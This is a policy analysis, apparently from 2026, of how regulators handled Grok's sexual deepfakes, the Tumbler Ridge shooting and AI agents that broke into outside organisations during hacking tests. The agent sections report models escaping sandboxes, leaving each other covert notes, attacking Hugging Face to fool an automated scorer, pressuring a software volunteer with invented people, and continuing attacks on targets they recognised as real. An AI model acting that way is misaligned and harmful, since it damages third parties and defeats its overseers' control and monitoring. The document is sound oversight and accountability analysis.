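Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) lists many of the other early responses. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexual images or face legal action.

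Privacy regulators followed, with Britain's Information Commissioner's Office announcing that it was investigating both X and xAI (ICO, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's European company (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The European Commission had already asked X about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot posted antisemitic content (IT-Online). In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all its internal records about Grok until at least the end of the year (Brussels Signal, *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral*, 2026).

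| Authority and date (2026) | Legal basis | What it demanded or examined | Company's response and latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia, 10–11 January | Powers to block online services | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes | X offered safeguards; both countries had restored access by early February |
| UK: Ofcom, 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | Binding requests for information | X tightened age checks on pornography; no provisional finding by mid-October |
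| Canada: Privacy Commissioner, 15 January | Federal privacy law | Numbers of harmful images, safeguards, risk assessments | Companies disputed the findings and refused to suspend the tool; breach found on 11 June |
| California: attorney general, January | State law | Cease-and-desist letter to xAI | xAI restricted the tool in the same month |
| European Commission, 26 January | Digital Services Act | Preservation of records; assessment of Grok's risks | No outcome by 3 December |
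| France: Paris prosecutors, February | Criminal law | Search of X's premises; interview with Musk | US Justice Department reportedly refused to help |
| UK: ICO, 3 February | Data protection law | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully | Formal investigations opened |
| Ireland: Data Protection Commission, 17 February | Data protection law | Use of Europeans' personal data in the images | Inquiry opened |
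| Oregon and Virginia: attorneys general, November | Consumer protection | Lawsuits alleging that SpaceX misled users about safety | SpaceX blamed users who broke its rules; cases pending |

An authority could examine only the parts of Grok covered by the law it was enforcing. Britain's Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share or find through a search. A chatbot that makes an image for one person in private may fall outside it, so Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made with Grok's own app. Ofcom was able to investigate X, where the same software posted images publicly.

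The Canadian privacy commissioner could investigate both X and xAI, because Canada's privacy law applies to a foreign company with a "real and substantial connection" to the country. X had about 8.8 million daily users there and xAI about 1.3 million, and both sold subscriptions. But while Britain's Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, the commissioner cannot fine a company or order it to do anything, as Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) pointed out in announcing the findings. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show it was safe. They declined, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits.

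### Did they share evidence?

Some regulators worked together, mostly within the same country or the EU. Ofcom said it was in close contact with the ICO, another UK regulator. The European Commission worked with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because X's European company is in Ireland, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The Canadian report lists the companies' written answers and public material as evidence, but mentions none from a foreign regulator. Authorities may have exchanged more in confidence, but the public record suggests that they mostly worked in parallel.

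The investigating countries probably duplicated much of their work. An obvious question for any of them was whether the companies had considered the danger before launch. The Canadian commissioner found that xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk and had not assessed the public @Grok account separately. X had assessed an earlier image model but did not update that assessment to cover the new one until March 2026, after the scandal.

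In Europe, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found much the same in X's published risk reports. None of the three mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Ofcom is also examining whether X's risk assessment was good enough. The laws impose different duties, but the underlying documents must overlap a great deal. An investigator in London could have used the Canadian documents months before the commissioner published the findings in June.

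Results from testing the product would be even easier to share. In February, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would try out X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A regulator can run an audit like this without the company's help and need not reveal any of the company's secrets. But a company can change its safeguards overnight, so the results date quickly and another regulator would need them within days.

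The Commission's order to preserve records may also help other countries. As long as X has to keep its internal Grok records for the Commission, they will still exist if a prosecutor in Paris or a regulator in Ottawa requests them. But the order lasts only until the end of 2026, and the Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December. Unless the Commission extends the order, X may be free to start deleting some of the evidence in January 2027.

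### Did a fix made for one country reach the others?

xAI made its first technical changes on 8 January, when it blocked requests to the @Grok account for sexual deepfakes of identifiable people and limited that account's image tool to paying users. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they extended the block on sexual deepfakes to the rest of Grok on 14 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok stopped, in all countries, altering photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, but stopped generating new images of that kind only where they were illegal.

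The worldwide restriction therefore benefited users even in countries that had done nothing. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on 19 January that the tool had kept operating in the United States with little government intervention, yet Americans got the same limits on editing photographs as Britons. The local restriction helps victims much less because it depends on where the user is. A woman in Toronto gains little from a Canadian block if someone in a country without such a law can still make the picture and send it to her employer.

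Outside measurements confirm that the public feed changed. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images from @Grok showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. But the same update reported that Grok's own app and website could produce far more explicit images than the account on X. The New York Times also reported, about a week after the changes of 14 January, that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website. These findings are hard to reconcile with what the companies told Canada. xAI may have added a filter in all three places that worked badly in two of them.

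The regulators had most effect on the part of Grok that everyone could see. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### Was this an easy case?

Just Security argues that countries failed to coordinate even though they all agreed that something was wrong. No country protects child sexual abuse material as free speech, and major governments responded within days, but none of them could act for the others. The company then did the minimum that each country's law required. If countries cannot coordinate in a case like this, they will do worse when they disagree about what is wrong.

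The argument is strong for the images of children, but CCDH counted only about 23,000 of those among its 3 million, which is less than 1%. Most of the rest showed adults, and the law on those was much less settled. In Britain, for example, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February, a month after the scandal peaked. The case was harder than Just Security allows, because governments agreed more on whether the pictures were wrong than on which were illegal.

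An international channel for reporting child sexual abuse material also already existed. American companies report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police in other countries. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, the centre has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless. Better diplomacy between regulators would not have fixed this, because someone had to make xAI complete its reports properly.

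A counterargument to Just Security is that parallel pressure worked. Within three weeks of the first reports, X had limited the tool for everyone, faster than any single country could have completed an investigation. A company facing ten separate threats, including blocking, fines and criminal charges, has good reason to adopt one worldwide restriction. A single international body might have needed more than three weeks to agree on its first letter. The costs have also kept rising, and Clubic reports that SpaceX, before its stock-market listing, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

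The timing fits this account but does not prove it. The companies say they began to respond on 28 December, before any regulator had contacted them, and bad publicity alone might have forced the same changes. Two other facts weaken the account. CCDH's 3 million images all date from 29 December to 8 January, so most of the known harm was done before the first technical fix took effect. X's first remedy, limiting the tool to subscribers, was also partly commercial. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards, which AI Forensics describes as monetising the restriction.

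Faster sharing between investigators would not have prevented those 3 million images, because no regulator completes an inquiry in ten days. An emergency power to suspend the tool might have prevented them. Indonesia and Malaysia used such a power, though only for their own users. Ofcom, by contrast, has to go to court. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that even an interim blocking order needs about as much evidence as a full one. The letter suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to act in urgent cases. A regulator could do real damage by using such a power against lawful speech, which is the best reason to keep a court involved. A judge can still hear an urgent application in a day if the law sets a lower threshold for it.

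The authorities have been slow to hold anyone responsible since. By October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December, while the Commission's investigation under the older law was still open. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban at least removes the argument about which images are illegal, but it will depend on the same kind of slow enforcement.

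### Tumbler Ridge

Regulators could see Grok's images by opening X. In the case of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, only the company had seen the warning signs.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known of the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025, when its automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the shooting. By then the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became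 public.

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or in distress, and reporting all of them would overwhelm the police and send armed officers to the homes of many harmless users. But an automated filter had already flagged this account, and it had reached a dozen human reviewers, several of whom were worried. Few accounts can get that far, so the company could have reported such cases without reporting everyone who writes about violence.

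The border made the decision harder because staff in California had to judge a threat in a remote Canadian town, with no Canadian authority to consult informally. A local police officer could have checked the name against earlier calls to the house, which OpenAI could not do. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack in February.

OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it would no longer expect a user to reveal a target, a method and a time before it considered a referral. It also said it would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and do more to detect banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. In June the Canadian government introduced a bill with safety requirements for AI chatbots, which the privacy commissioner welcomed. The looser criteria can protect people anywhere,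 but a direct contact with the Canadian police doesn't help people in other countries where OpenAI has users, such as Norway and Brazil.

A case like this does not need a large international response. Gomez and colleagues applied their escalation criteria to ten incidents, including one they call a "failed escalation of credible risk signal". Under those criteria, it needed no action between governments. That seems correct, since one call to the right police force would have been enough, provided someone at the company knew whom to call.

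### A joint inquiry: Clearview AI

Privacy regulators have investigated together for years. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. In July 2020 the British ICO and its Australian counterpart, the OAIC, opened a joint investigation into the company. They relied on a memorandum between the two offices and on the Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement, which lets privacy regulators share confidential evidence. The arrangement is not binding, so a regulator may decline to cooperate.

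The OAIC and the ICO gathered evidence together but decided separately, because their laws and penalties differ. In October 2021 the OAIC found that Clearview had broken Australian law and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. In May 2022 the ICO fined the company about £7.5 million and made a similar order for people in Britain. The two offices avoided asking the same questions twice, and neither had to wait for the other's conclusion.

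Enforcing the results was much harder. Clearview argued that a British regulator had no power over an American company whose customers were all foreign police and security agencies. In October 2023 a British tribunal agreed and overturned the fine. It accepted that the service was connected with monitoring people in Britain, but held that the work of foreign governments lay outside British data protection law. In October 2025, more than five years after the inquiry began, a higher tribunal reversed this decision, ruling that a private company is not exempt from the law just because it sells to foreign states. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

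Australia established its jurisdiction sooner. A tribunal there upheld the main findings in May 2023, and Clearview dropped its appeal that August. A year later the Australian privacy commissioner announced no further action against the company, which left it unclear whether Clearview had ever deleted the images. Shared evidence helped both countries establish what Clearview had done, but neither could put much pressure on the company because it had no significant business in either.

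X and xAI are more exposed than Clearview because they have paying users in Britain, Canada and the EU, and British data protection law expressly covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the country. A joint privacy inquiry into Grok would therefore have had better prospects than the one into Clearview. The ICO and the Canadian commissioner also knew how to run one, having investigated the genetic-testing company 23andMe together in 2024 and 2025. But in early 2026 they opened separate investigations into Grok, less than three weeks apart.

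## Who investigated when AI agents under test broke into outside organisations in 2026?

The companies that developed the AI agents did most of the investigating. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers while testers were measuring how well the agents could hack. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, over many steps.) The developer's logs were usually the fullest record of these break-ins, though one victim and one government testing body also had records. A few outside researchers got access by invitation, and in October the EU's AI Office said it had begun sending formal questions.

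Developers routinely run such tests before releasing a model, to find out how much damage a criminal could do with it. The usual exercise is a "capture the flag", in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Testers switch off the filters that stop customers from hacking with the model, because the filters would hide what it can do. Outsiders are then safe only if the agent can't reach them or chooses not to attack them.

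### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company with offices in New York and Paris, hosts AI models and datasets for download. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. It had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was responsible. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

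OpenAI's technical report describes how the company found out that the model was its own. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert drew attention to odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

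Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its systems, and it worked out the cause with OpenAI by comparing what each company had found. The first public statement, by OpenAI (2026), said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which slightly overstates OpenAI's role. OpenAI's alert concerned a separate attack by agents on its own systems, six days after the agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face.

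The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could fetch software through an internal service, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They also used the service to leave one another notes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many had been set impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

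OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July heavy use by the agents brought the software service down. Responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control, closed the gaps they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI did not mention any of these warnings in its public statements in July. It described them in August and conceded that some could have triggered an earlier response.

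Besides affecting Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's update of 28 July. The technical report names one service, Modal, where the agents took over a customer's application, and calls another "Organization 1".

### Anthropic's three incidents, and then four

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it had been using. When it published its report on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the incidents,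 and was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

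Three incidents were known in July. Anthropic's assessment of 9 September covers a fourth, which dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The number of organisations affected is less clear, because Anthropic describes the victims of the January incident only as "third parties", and the owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package arguably count too.

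The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, until it came to light during preparations for an outside review. This is a good argument for outside reviews. If someone had caught the case at the time, Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the other test environments before the later incidents, which began in April.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulations. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had also praised the research model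 for stopping by itself, but that model continued its attack in most re-runs. A regulator who relied on the July report might have concluded that the main problem was a network setting and that newer models were behaving better.

### British testers, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own case in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and that staff stopped the tests within about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting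 harm, so this was closer to a near miss than an incident.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so there was no barrier for them to break. Anthropic does not count the case among its four because AISI ran the tests. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day of discovery. AISI also told GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, and published its findings on 4 August.

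Meta acknowledged a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. Irregular had left internet access open, and Meta's model exploited a weakness in the systems of one organisation, which Meta did not name. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Meta confirmed the incident after the news site The Information reported it, and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as very brief and vague.

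Google's case was older but became public last. In a test run by Irregular in May, its Gemini model guessed credentials and got into three websites that it treated as part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Wall Street Journal made the case public on 18 September. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google had kept it quiet for months.

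| Case | Who noticed | Who learned of it, and when | Affected organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; the public on 21 July | Hugging Face (US and France), a Modal customer, accounts on other services |
| Anthropic, from January | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August | Irregular and three organisations on 27 July; the public on 30 July and 9 September | Unnamed, countries undisclosed |
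| AISI, 25–28 July | AISI on 28 July | National Cyber Security Centre the same day; the public on 4 August | GitHub users and others, countries undisclosed |
| Meta, date undisclosed | Undisclosed when Meta confirmed the case | The public on 5 August | One, unnamed |
| Google, May | Unclear | The public on 18 September | Three, unnamed |

Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's and Google's all happened in tests that Irregular had built or run. An aviation investigator who found the same contractor behind faults at three airlines would have warned all the other airlines at once. In this case, Anthropic told Irregular and publicly urged other developers to check their records, and Meta's case emerged within a week. This worked reasonably well, but it depended on one company deciding to look and then to publish.

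### Who could have demanded the logs?

All four developers are American, so American authorities were best placed to get the evidence. Prosecutors who suspect a crime can obtain a company's logs with a search warrant or a grand jury subpoena. This is the strongest power to compel evidence, but it is poorly suited to these cases because the main federal statute against breaking into computers requires intent, and nobody at these companies seems to have intended a break-in.

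Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, but the companies' accounts do not describe what the police did in response. OpenAI's description of its own response mentions lawyers, security firms, outside researchers and the affected companies, but no government agency. Anthropic's July report mentions no agency either. Neither refers to an investigation by a federal agency or by California, whose attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. This is weak evidence that no such investigation took place, because authorities seldom announce an inquiry at an early stage.

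The clearest federal response came from Congress, where Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, sent Meta's chief executive 18 questions on 7 August. The letter asked for a timeline of the incident, complete transcripts, and whether Meta had notified any federal agency. It gave Meta until 7 September to answer, but a senator acting alone cannot subpoena documents as a congressional committee can.

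The Commerce Department already had agreements to test new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Fortune (2026), but these cover evaluations before release and give it no power to investigate accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, cited the Hugging Face breach and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report only events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have required OpenAI to report that breach. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach, which probably explains the mismatch.

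In Britain, AISI had run the tests and held the logs, so it did not have to demand anything. But it is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, so it could not have ordered Anthropic to hand over the transcripts of Anthropic's own incidents. British police could have sought those transcripts in a criminal investigation, but would have needed help from the United States and some reason to think a British organisation was among the victims.

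Authorities would have had trouble finding out which companies were affected. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is reasonable, since a company that has just lost its credentials may not want the attention. But suppose the organisation that Anthropic had not yet reached was a small firm in Portugal. The Portuguese authorities could have examined the firm's servers and asked for Anthropic's transcripts through mutual legal assistance, but they would have had no reason to, because neither they nor the firm knew that anything had happened.

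### The EU inquiry so far

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Before then, it could ask for information but could not punish a refusal.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent each company a formal request for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The formal request matters because under the Act the Commission can fine a company for ignoring it or giving a misleading answer.

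On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, external evaluation, and the monitoring of how models are used. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

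On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the October requests had asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had hit any organisations based in the EU. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. They had not opened as of 6 December. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

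More than four months after the first disclosure, the EU's main regulator for these models was apparently still trying to establish whether there had been a European victim. Hugging Face might count as one because it has a Paris office and many European users. OpenAI says the agents took credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions, but it does not name the regions. In the other cases, the Commission depends on the companies to tell it whether there was a European victim.

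### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. In October lawyers argued that the incidents fall outside the AI Office's authority because they happened during tests. The Act's wording gives this argument a good deal of support. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still used only for research or prototyping, and OpenAI describes the model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release.

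The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The text gives this view some support too, because Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the reference to development would have very little effect. On this reading, a company that sells powerful models in the EU has to consider how its tests might affect others, and OpenAI's missed warnings would be evidence that it had not done so carefully enough.

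The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became one when the agents reached the internet. This argument seems weak, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and these incidents were accidents.

The Commission's best case probably concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. Agents running Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI was no longer testing an unreleased model. OpenAI could reply that the version under test had fewer safeguards than the one it sells, and that Sol played the smaller part. Anthropic seems better protected, since it says all four incidents occurred in evaluations it regularly runs before release.

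The lawyers' reading also has a policy argument in its favour. Regulators want developers to find out what a model can do before they release it, and fines for a test that goes wrong could lead companies to test less or keep quiet about the results. But Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model. A law that protects outsiders only from released models misses a growing share of the danger, because developers keep powerful models for internal use. A reasonable compromise would let companies test what they like but hold them responsible for containing the test.

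### How far could outsiders check the companies' accounts?

Outsiders could check the attack on Hugging Face best because the company had its own logs. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure to say more (Fortune, 2026). A month later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

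For that analysis, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, largely with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's first statement had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. After Wijk and colleagues noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more complete set.

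OpenAI still decided what the investigators could look at. It chose the dates under investigation, and both the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. That left out much of what a safety investigator would most want to know, such as why an internal team's observation in May did not reach the people who let the tests resume in July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

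Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have this worry, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

Anthropic has promised METR better terms, which let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying case, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it. But the victims are unnamed, so outsiders cannot ask them whether Anthropic has described the damage correctly. Meta's brief statement contained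 almost nothing outsiders could check.

Anthropic deserves considerable credit for disclosing the break-ins. The affected organisations had not noticed them, so Anthropic could probably have fixed the problem and said nothing. It told them within four days of starting its search, published its account three days later, and then corrected that account even though the correction was unflattering. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already gone public and had found one of OpenAI's hostnames. But OpenAI also disclosed the ignored alerts of May and June, which no outsider could have known about.

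The press has named only two companies as targets of the EU's planned investigations, and they are the two that disclosed the most. Disclosure may not be the reason, since OpenAI's case was by far the largest and Google and Meta may have received requests that nobody has reported. Other developers may still conclude that it is safer to say little. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers, with access to the models and their training data, lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model without being invited, but only if the Act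 covers the test.

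## What must frontier AI developers report, to whom, and can the report cross a border?

A duty to report gets information to an authority before anyone there knows what to ask for. This would have helped with the break-ins of 2026, some of which the victims had not noticed. In July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Most of these duties apply only after someone has suffered serious harm, and the authority that receives the report often has no clear permission to share it with another country.

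### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, known in the Act as models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, sets no number of days. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not include near misses.

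The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. If its model contributed to a serious incident, a signatory must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes in its summary of the Code that the reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

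The Code also covers some near misses, but the developer decides which ones matter, even though it has the most to lose. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that a developer must act on a near miss only if it has reason to believe the event materially undermines its earlier case for accepting the model's risks. The AI Office would then probably learn of the event from an updated document about the model rather than an incident report.

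Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened, or ten days if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was disrupted. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider doesn't need their permission to make the change, so an authority that wants to keep the old version has to act quickly.

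This duty has no practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but not Article 73 itself. Until those rules apply, however, Article 73 has no systems to cover. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore tells firms that reporting starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

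It also changed who will receive some Article 73 reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then promptly inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Dublin and its hiring tool causes serious harm in Lisbon, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority, but this provision does not require it to tell the Portuguese one.

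### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *SB 53* defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, modifies or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model);
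- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category requires no harm, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

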